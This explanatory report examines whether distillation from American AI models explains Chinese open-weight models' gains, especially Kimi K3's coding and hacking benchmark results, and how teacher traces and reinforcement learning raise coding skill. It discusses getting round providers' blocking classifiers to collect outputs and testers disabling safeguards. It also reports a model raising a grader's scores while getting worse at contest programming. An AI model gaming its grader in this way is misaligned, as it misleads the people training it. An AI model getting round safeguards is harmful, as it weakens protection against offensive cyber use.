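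Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a large shortage of computing power, because American companies can copy too, especially from developers that publish their methods. It also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Copying therefore hasn't removed their need to do research, which fits the sceptics' view that these companies do a great deal of their own.

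Kimi K3 is the sceptics' best example of such work. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, in a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Most open-weight models had stayed near one trillion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's gains to three methods and denied that Moonshot had copied existing models, as 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported:

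- An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, which Huang said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as would normally take 40 trillion.
- Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running record of earlier text where ordinary attention stores data for every token. Long documents then need much less memory.
- Attention residuals, which let each layer of the model choose what to use from earlier layers. Huang said they make the finished model 25% more efficient to run.

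Outsiders can check the designs, though not the claimed gains. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) includes an analysis of K3's released weights that identifies the components that carry out this choice between layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes replacing the attention method from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next with Moonshot's. In test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, this raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The improvement spread through a published method, without a teacher model.

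It is less clear how much of K3's performance the designs explain. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, gives an approximately 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2, meaning that K3 gets more ability from a given amount of training. But it attributes the gain to the architecture together with "refined training and data recipes", and the data could include teacher outputs. The gain is also measured against Moonshot's own earlier model, and American developers have presumably become more efficient as well.

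Dean Ball, a critic at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to the same Chinese report. But The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. Lambert and Brand think models pick up such habits in fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. K3 could have picked up this habit that way and still have gained most of its ability from Moonshot's own training.

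### Chips outside China

The sceptics still have to explain where the computing power came from. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lambert and Brand say that Chinese developers' access to restricted chips, including chips they use in countries such as Malaysia, grew massively in the six to nine months before July 2026, but they give no figures. The White House has alleged that Moonshot obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. If true, this would help explain the source of the computing power. It would also support the government's case for tighter controls.

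Chinese developers have also had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips for training. That advantage may not last. Two days after K3's launch, demand was close to exhausting Moonshot's capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers.

A 3 December report by VOA, the American broadcaster, suggests that foreign chips matter. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to over a year. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips.

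But distillation can partly substitute for chips, which complicates the argument. Lambert himself calls it "a shortcut to more compute". A developer that can't buy enough chips can pay an American company to generate training data on that company's chips, which he thinks is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. The evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3, one of Epoch's main examples, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. If the guess is right, distillation helps about as much as the whole efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for K3, and L₀ is probably much longer than the sceptics think.

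### Distillation as ordinary practice

Many developers distil, including American ones. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in training the year's leading models, and China's commerce ministry says it is widely used in both China and the United States. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard technique together with abuses such as faked identities. Much American distillation uses a company's own models or open-weight ones, so it doesn't show that American companies distil closed rivals' models, as Chinese developers allegedly have. MindStudio, a software vendor, says on its blog that Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled a rival's models, but the post gets some dates wrong.

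The Zyphra post notes that American developers pay experts, through companies such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. It argues that Chinese developers could hire experts at home if they lost access to American models, but prefer models because they are much cheaper. Building up a supply of expert data would take time, however. Lambert and Brand found on a visit in April that Chinese developers seemed to buy very little outside data, and did not hear of new companies starting to sell it until July.

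### What the view predicts

The sceptics expect some loss if American companies cut off access. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field in which American models are far ahead, and he and Brand put the gain at "a few months on a specific domain". Hacking may be such a field, since closed models made a large advance there in April 2026. The cyber lag is only four to seven months, so on the sceptics' estimate distillation could account for a large part of it.

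Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would hurt some Chinese developers sooner than limits on chips, because distillation limits affect the fine-tuning of updates between major releases, while chip limits affect the long training runs behind those releases. Developers could also keep some of the benefit of distillation after losing access to a teacher model's reasoning traces. The experiments in *CoT-Proxy* transferred a teacher's skill at long tasks from its actions alone, though Lambert considers the traces nearly essential.

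Neither Lambert nor the Zyphra researcher gives a figure for the total effect of distillation. Their view implies that, without distillation from frontier models, Chinese developers would use more computing power and rely more on open-weight teachers, paid experts and their own models' successful attempts. They would start more slowly in fields where American models had just moved ahead, but the lag would barely change as long as they kept their chips.

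## The view that distillation passes on ordinary coding skill but not the hardest exploit work

A more specific view holds that distillation improves some skills more than others, whereas the accusers and the sceptics both treat a model's ability as a single quantity. American providers answer ordinary programming questions freely but block most advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trains on their answers would end up with a model that is strong at programming but much weaker at hacking. If so, stopping distillation would set back open-weight models' programming ability but do little to delay the attacks that defenders worry about most.

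### The argument from blocked outputs

The argument appeared in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a July news report on Moonshot's new model. It has four steps:

1. Providers run classifiers that block advanced offensive requests. Anthropic does this for Claude.
2. A developer that collects Claude's answers through customer accounts therefore gets plenty of programming, general knowledge and agentic work, but few finished exploits.
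3. A student model becomes good at what its examples show.
4. The student should therefore come close to its teacher on general tests and fall well short on exploits.

The Decoder offered this view as one possible explanation for K3's results. It noted that Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. It also noted that testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which revealed hacking skills that ordinary customers can hardly reach and so can hardly distil.

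The first two steps are only partly true. If another American company's model solved hacking exercises for Z.ai, as Anthropic reported, at least one provider's safeguards let useful answers through.

The third step is more doubtful. Anthropic says that students pick up general reasoning that also helps with hacking. If so, blocking hacking requests protects much less than the argument assumes. The students' test results are needed to judge how strong this effect is.

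### The July tests of Kimi K3

The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the UK and US governments' testing institutes, appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3. One of its two tests came from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), published in May. That test consists of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets the flawed source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the test measures skill at exploiting a known flaw rather than finding one.

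An automatic check records how far the model gets through 16 steps. The model must first run the flawed code, then make it malfunction, then gain limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that keeps damage within the engine. It must then get past the sandbox, take control of the program and finally achieve arbitrary code execution.

K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading US models. The score credits partial progress, and K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading US models achieved it on an average of 20.

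The other test was "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten runs, whereas the two strongest closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals probably don't explain its lower scores.

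These results fit the prediction in step 4. K3 had scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular general benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It was far behind on exploits, and furthest behind on the most severe ones.

### Irregular's tests and Kimi K2 Thinking

The security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and put it through three sets of tests, which it describes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on the first set, Atomic Tasks, which consists of self-contained technical problems. It solved several that involved cryptographic attacks, memory corruption and browser exploitation, often by adapting public exploit techniques.

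The second set, CyScenarioBench, consists of multi-stage attacks. K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve any of them. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on this set. Closed models began solving its tasks in early 2026, about half a year before K3 did. On FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified solves.

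Irregular found the same broad pattern as the governments, with good results on bounded tasks and poor ones on the hardest. But half a year is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for other open-weight models. If distillation could not pass on an exploit skill, that skill should have taken longer to appear than other cyber skills.

Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, also did worse on some hacking tests than on coding. CAISI gives these success rates, in per cent:

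| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software bugs) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting web applications) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |

K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by about 7 points on coding and 33 on Cybench. A simple way to express the blocked-outputs prediction is

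extra gap = (gap on hacking) − (gap on coding)

which should be clearly positive when a student is compared with its teacher. With GPT-5 as the teacher and Cybench as the hacking test, the extra gap is about 27 points. With Claude Opus 4 as the teacher it is about −4, because K2 Thinking was closer to Opus 4 on Cybench than on coding. The result depends on which company Moonshot is supposed to have copied.

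Opus 4 also trailed GPT-5 by 27 points on Cybench while beating it by 4 on coding. Its shortfall on Cybench relative to coding was therefore 30 points, larger than K2 Thinking's, and the accusations of unauthorised distillation don't concern Opus 4. Models with similar coding scores can evidently differ widely in hacking for reasons unrelated to blocked outputs. CAISI's table thus gives the view little support, even though one of its columns appears to fit it perfectly.

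### What public American models could do

A student can learn only from what its teacher shows to customers. The July assessment doesn't measure this, because the institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards off. Lee and Brumley come closer. In their May paper they tested eight models on general sale through the providers' ordinary paid services, along with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had let them use under a special agreement. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each, a turn being one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The number of flaws, out of 41, on which six of the models reached each level was:

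| Level | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 38 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| Limited control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

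None of the eight public models achieved arbitrary code execution under these conditions, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. K3's score of zero in July was therefore no worse than that of the best publicly available American models in May. It is also the result to expect from an ordinary lag. A model launched in July and four to seven months behind would match closed models from December to March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

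The table does not show why the public models failed. The Decoder would attribute the failures to the classifiers. Lee and Brumley think the public models lacked the reasoning ability, and when they reviewed the runs, they did not report refusals among the main problems. If they are right, a student model distilled from Opus 4.7 would have learned no complete exploits even if Anthropic had blocked nothing. Once a provider sells a model that has the skill, however, the classifiers would have to keep student models from learning it.

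The Chinese models also trailed on the middle rungs of the ladder, where American providers did not block the work. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained limited control inside the sandbox on 12 to 16 flaws. GLM-5.1 did so on 3. Kimi K2.6 did so on none, or on 3 when it got automatic reminders during the run. Blocked outputs can't easily explain this part of the gap, because a developer could have bought examples of such work. However, thousands of exploit requests would be more likely to get its accounts banned than two researchers' experiments.

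### Other explanations for the same pattern

K3's weakness at hacking in general is less certain than its weakness on V8, which is an unusually well-defended target. The institutes normally combine many tests into one cyber score. K3's score is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run, so it has a wider margin of error. AISI said it would run the broader tests from its July lag study on K3 once Moonshot had published the weights.

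The gap between K3's general ability and its skill at the hardest exploit work may also be smaller than it seems, which would weaken the argument. K3's general scores come from popular public benchmarks, which Epoch AI says may overrate open-weight models.

Irregular instead thinks the gap exists because K3, though it has most of the security knowledge it needs, is less reliable at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks. The network results are compatible with this. TechInformed notes that later steps in "The Last Ones" require longer sequences of actions as well as more specialist knowledge, so a model that loses track during long tasks would stall in the second half whatever its training data contained. The explanation also fits the first Mythos Preview results, in which complete exploits usually took between 110 and 200 turns.

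But running out of turns was not the main problem on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley found that runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. They didn't test K3, and a model can lose track of a plan long before it runs out of turns, so their finding is weaker evidence against Irregular's explanation than against a simple shortage of turns. If Irregular is right, K3 should also have fallen behind on long programming projects, which no classifier blocks.

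The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the frontier in mathematics as well as in cyber, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Blocked outputs can't explain the mathematics gap, because providers have no reason to block mathematics. Perhaps student models copy a teacher's routine work well and its hardest work badly in every subject. If so, the view is right that distillation fails to pass on the hardest exploit skill but wrong about the reason, and loosening or tightening the classifiers would make little difference.

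### What happened when Moonshot trained K3 further

A model given little practice at writing exploits would show the same pattern as one whose teacher model refused to demonstrate them. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a partial test of this. Announced on 23 October, it is K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

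Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's engineers saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily as this training grew. They traced the rise to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release they removed both and kept the general coding tasks. They compared versions on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual defences on.

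Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data left in | 90.5% |

All four scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test may be very small. If so, removing the security data lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could be chance. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

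On these figures, K3's weakness at exploits lasted about three months, and Moonshot removed most of it even though it filtered out the security data it could identify. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the skill came with broad coding data. That is a little generous, since the unfiltered version had practised security tasks and the filter may have missed some relevant material. Getting better at long tasks doesn't fully explain the gain either. K3.1 Pro improved much less on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, scoring 61.2% against K3's 55.95%, though the two tests have different scales.

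This is consistent with the claim that distillation can't teach the hardest exploit work. If Moonshot is right, the exploit skill came from its own reinforcement learning. People may take the claim as reassurance that blocking hacking requests will keep the skill out of open-weight models. That conclusion is harder to defend, because blocking those requests did not keep the skill out for long, and GLM-5.3 was earlier evidence of this.

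The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures. Maier found nothing about the training data in the announcement, so teacher outputs may have contributed to K3.1 Pro as well. Moonshot could have drawn on the Claude exchanges that Anthropic counted from May to July. Moonshot's in-house test is also easier than ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of the in-house tasks but on none of ExploitBench's V8 flaws, so K3.1 Pro could solve 81% of the in-house tasks and still do badly on ExploitBench.

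### What would refute the view

The view can be tested only if "the hardest exploit work" means a fixed set of tasks. In July, full exploits against V8 marked the limit of what open-weight models could do. By December, frontier models had moved on to attacking a hardened simulated network with no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, succeeded there in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Open-weight models will always have some task they can't yet do, but that alone isn't evidence that distillation fails to teach it.

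The view predicts that, on fixed tasks, students will show an extra gap, and only on skills that their teachers' providers block. Equally large extra gaps in models with no suspected teacher, like the one Opus 4 showed against GPT-5, would be strong evidence against the view. Equally large gaps on hard tasks that nobody blocks, such as research mathematics, would count against the blocked-outputs explanation in particular. Evidence of both kinds already exists, but it comes from a few models and from tests that differ in difficulty.

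A controlled experiment would be more decisive. A researcher could train one copy of a model on a strong teacher's ordinary coding answers, with all security material removed, and give a second copy the same amount of training on coding answers from a weaker source. If the first copy's lead on exploits were as large as its lead on coding, blocking the teacher's security outputs would not protect much.

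K3.1 Pro also allows a quicker check, since Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 4 November. If independent testers ran it on ExploitBench and it achieved arbitrary code execution on many of the 41 flaws, a model trained without identified security data would have done what, on this view, students of public models can't. If the number stayed near zero, there would be much stronger evidence of a gap between ordinary coding and the hardest exploits than Moonshot's own test provides.

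## How teacher outputs and machine-checked practice raise coding skill

Coding offers the best public measurements of how much a model gains from a teacher and how much from its own practice, because researchers can train copies of one small model in different ways and run the same tests on each.

### Training on a teacher's traces

A company that distils its own model can use the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose that, partway through a program, the teacher gives a 70% probability to the token "if" and 30% to "try". At each position in the text, training reduces

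loss = −Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token. The loss is lowest when the student also gives 70% and 30%.

A customer of a closed model does not see q. Each answer shows one token per position, which the teacher picked at random according to q, and fine-tuning uses −log p for that token alone. Over many answers, however, the token frequencies approximate q. If 1,000 answers reach this point in the program, about 700 will continue with "if" and 300 with "try". The average of −log p is then close to the sum above, and training pushes the student towards the same split. A developer who can't see the probabilities therefore needs more answers to teach the student the same thing.

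The trace of a coding session mixes the model's text with the computer's replies. The model writes a note about what to try, runs a command, reads the result and continues until it submits a patch. The student needs to learn to write the notes and commands, but not the replies, so the loss becomes

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for tokens that the teacher wrote and 0 for everything else.

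Developers can also run tests on the teacher's patches and throw away the sessions that failed. The student trains only on the teacher's successes, so in principle it could become more reliable than the teacher. In the published experiments, small students usually end up well behind their teachers.

### Why imitation looked like a dead end in 2023

Early attempts to copy closed models mostly failed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, largely from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers to 255 prompts as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's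 confident, well-organised style, and one model asked to compare two machine-learning methods gave a tidy list in which every point was wrong.

Narrow copying worked much better. Training on 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test brought the student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

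Distillation had changed in several ways by 2025. The chat answers of 2023 mostly gave conclusions, whereas reasoning traces also show the steps that led to them, including wrong turns. Training sets were also larger. The one DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had nearly 30 times as many tokens as the largest set from 2023. DeepSeek also checked the reasoning examples and kept only the correct ones. The student models were stronger to begin with, as the 2023 researchers had recommended. No experiment separates the effects of all these changes, so the improvement can't be credited to traces alone.

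### Coding agents trained on Claude's work

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, took 128 Python projects, broke working code in various ways, and kept each bug that made at least one existing test fail. This gave about 50,000 repair tasks, each with an automatic check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers kept at most three successes per task, because repeated successes on easy tasks made the student model worse. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the records of the remaining 5,016 successful attempts.

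The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, rose from about 7% to 40.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same agent program (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). Scores from different agent programs are hard to compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved 33.6% of the issues in one program and 53.0% in another.

The first few hundred traces helped most. With 500 traces from two older teachers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the same student reached 28.2%. Using ten times as many traces from a stronger teacher added only 12 points. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with 3,321 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A student with 14 billion parameters improved little after about 800 traces, while one with 32 billion was still improving at 3,200. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also reports that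 larger students gain more from extra data. Leading open-weight models are far larger than any of these students, so they can probably benefit from many more traces.

Jain and colleagues also measured how much the teacher's thoughts contributed. Their largest student scored 7.0% before training, 30.4% after training on Claude's actions alone, and 34.4% after training on both actions and thoughts. The actions accounted for about 23 of the 27 points gained. If this holds generally, hiding a model's reasoning protects only a small part of its coding skill from being copied. But these thoughts were notes between commands, and a reasoning model's long traces may contribute more.

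The choice of tasks can matter more than the thoughts did here. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a comparison of three models trained with the same distillation method on different sets of tasks. Two scored about 55% on SWE-bench Verified and the third scored 64.0%. Practice on one project also improves results on that project. When Yang and colleagues trained their finished student on another 700 traces from SymPy, a mathematics library, its score on SymPy issues rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with little loss elsewhere. The SymPy test had only 22 issues, but the gain agrees with the 2023 finding that narrow copying works best. It also suggests that a developer needs far fewer exchanges to teach a model one skill than to match another model overall.

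### Practice against a test suite

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model trains on its own attempts instead of a teacher's answers. Suppose two of a project's 41 tests fail because a function rejects 29 February as a date. The model receives the bug report and the code, and writes 16 patches. A computer applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests. A patch earns a reward of 1 if all 41 tests pass and 0 if any fail, so if four patches pass, those four earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0.

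Training then compares each patch with the rest of its group. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the advantage of patch i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing patch gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing patch about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to increase

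J = average over i of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − β × drift ]

where ρᵢ is the probability of patch i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Making a passing patch more likely increases J, and so does making a failing patch less likely. The clip function keeps ρᵢ within set limits, so that one lucky batch cannot change the model too much. The drift term measures how far the new model has moved from an earlier copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

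Because the tests don't identify which lines of a patch were right, every token of a passing attempt gets the same credit, even in useless steps. The model therefore needs a very large number of attempts to learn which steps matter.

If all 16 patches fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why a teacher is so useful at the start. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in about 85% of groups. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises the success rate to 10%, that share falls to about 19%. The model can then learn from four-fifths of its groups instead of one in seven, with the same amount of computing. Developers also choose tasks with this in mind. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a recipe called SWE-MeM that drops tasks whose own reference solution fails the tests, then keeps those the model solves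 some of the time, which left 2,194 tasks.

Running a real project's tests can be slow, and many projects are hard to set up automatically. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on GitHub issues without running tests. It rewarded each patch by how closely its text resembled the fix that human programmers had merged, on a scale from 0 to 1, with −1 for a badly formatted answer. Scoring patches this way takes little compute, but a correct patch that solves the problem differently earns little reward. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, similar to the SWE-smith result, but it wrote 500 patches for each issue and a selection procedure picked one, whereas the SWE-smith student had a single attempt.

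Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Llama on example solutions. It did worse on the issues than the reinforcement-learning version and, on average, lost ability in other subjects, while the reinforcement-learning version improved at mathematics and general coding. Llama had written the reasoning in those examples, so the result shows that practice beats copying the model's own answers, but not how practice compares with distilling from a much stronger model.

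### DeepSeek's R1, with and without examples

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The coding questions included programming-contest problems checked by hidden tests and real bugs from GitHub checked by the project's own tests.

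R1-Zero reasoned well but its text was hard to read, and it switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek went through four further stages:

1. It collected R1-Zero's correct solutions to a few thousand questions. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. It trained this model by reinforcement learning.
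3. It had the improved model answer many more questions, kept the correct answers, added general material such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the resulting 800,000 examples.
4. It did a further round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives these coding scores, with the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base, for comparison:

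| Model | LiveCodeBench (contest problems, %) | Codeforces (contest rating) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.2 | 1134 | 42.0 |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 50.0 | 1444 | 43.2 |
| After stage 1 | 57.5 | 1534 | 39.6 |
| After stage 2 | 63.5 | 1687 | 44.6 |
| After stage 3 | 64.6 | 1746 | 45.6 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 65.9 | 2029 | 49.2 |

The stage 1 model, fine-tuned on a few thousand rewritten traces, was better at contest programming than R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million attempts had yielded those traces. Examples can therefore quickly teach a model what took a lot of practice to discover. But the stage 1 model was far behind R1-Zero in mathematics, scoring 59.0% against 77.9% on the AIME competition.

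The ability to repair real software improved much less, with R1 only 7 points ahead of V3. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because their tests take a long time to run. Developers have since put much more effort into building software tasks that a computer can check.

The teacher in this recipe was DeepSeek's own model, though DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI models. As a check, DeepSeek trained a small Qwen mathematics model that predated OpenAI's o1 and so could not have seen reasoning traces. Practice alone raised its AIME score to 22.3%, which is still low, against 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version.

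### The teacher as grader, task writer and corrector

A teacher can also help with a model's practice.

Grading matters most for qualities that no test can check, such as whether an explanation of a bug is clear. To train R1 for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used the 66,000 pairs it kept, which took at least 264,000 judgments, to train a separate grader that scored answers from then on. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have covered a little over half that many judgments, though this grader dealt with general questions, not code.

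A model can learn to score well with this kind of grader without getting better at the task, a problem that test suites mostly avoid. As DeepSeek's training went on, the grader's scores rose while the model got worse at contest programming, so DeepSeek used the grader only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage 4. Having a model compare an answer with a known correct one was more reliable, but only when the answer was short and clear-cut.

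Writing tasks is cheap when working code already exists. The 50,000 SWE-smith tasks cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. A language model wrote some of the bugs, and a simple program created others by making changes such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator. Students trained on the program's bugs did about as well as those trained on the model's best ones (8.6% against 8.8% for a small student). Jain and colleagues likewise found that bug reports written by a model worked about as well as real ones (27.8% against 28.0%). For ordinary repair tasks, then, a developer doesn't need a frontier teacher to write the exercises.

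A teacher may matter more for tasks without existing tests. DeepSeek had the statements of 7,655 contest problems but not their tests, which the websites keep secret. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests, and DeepSeek used known correct and incorrect solutions to throw out bad tests. The same approach works with a closed teacher. Anthropic says some developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

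A teacher can also correct or complete the student's work. In SWE-MeM, the student (an Alibaba coding model with 30 billion parameters) solved the tasks itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote only the parts that teach a model to manage its memory in a long session. The developer then needs the teacher only for the skill that its own model lacks. Anthropic describes a related technique, in which DeepSeek gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This produces reasoning traces even when a provider hides the real ones. However, the traces are plausible reconstructions, and none of the published experiments covered here compares them with the originals.

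### What the outputs cost

A rough calculation shows how little money distillation takes. Anthropic's February total was about 16 million exchanges. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, and the price was $15 per million output tokens, then

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens, which cost $480,000

For the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the same assumptions give 300 million tokens and $4,500.

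Answers may have been much longer. At Lambert's upper estimate of 25,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $6 million if all the tokens were output tokens.

Agent sessions change the calculation because each step is a separate exchange, and the provider charges for reading the whole session again at every step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 29 steps on the issues it solved for Yang and colleagues. Take a session of 30 steps in which each step adds 1,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. Over the session, the model writes 15,000 tokens but reads about 435,000. At $15 per million tokens written and $3 per million read, a session costs about $1.53, and reading accounts for most of it. The results are as follows:

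| Exchanges | As single answers | As steps in 30-step sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 16 million examples, $480,000 | about 533,000 sessions, $816,000 |
| 150,000 | 150,000 examples, $4,500 | 5,000 sessions, $7,650 |

Many providers charge less for rereading the same text, which would lower the cost of the sessions. The main effect is that the number of examples falls by a factor of 30, to 5,000. That is still almost exactly the size of the set that took the SWE-smith student from 7% to 40%, though a developer that kept only successful sessions would have 1,800 at Claude's 36% success rate. DeepSeek's actual requests were not 5,000 coding sessions, so the example shows only that a count of exchanges means little without knowing what each one contained.

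The experiment was also cheap. Yang and colleagues capped each of Claude's attempts at $2, so all 17,906 cost less than $36,000. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1's reasoning training, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, not counting the base model or earlier experiments. Large developers raise billions, so they can afford both a teacher's answers and that amount of practice. Access to the best teachers is harder to get, as are enough chips to run practice on slow, realistic software tasks.

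### Where students stop short

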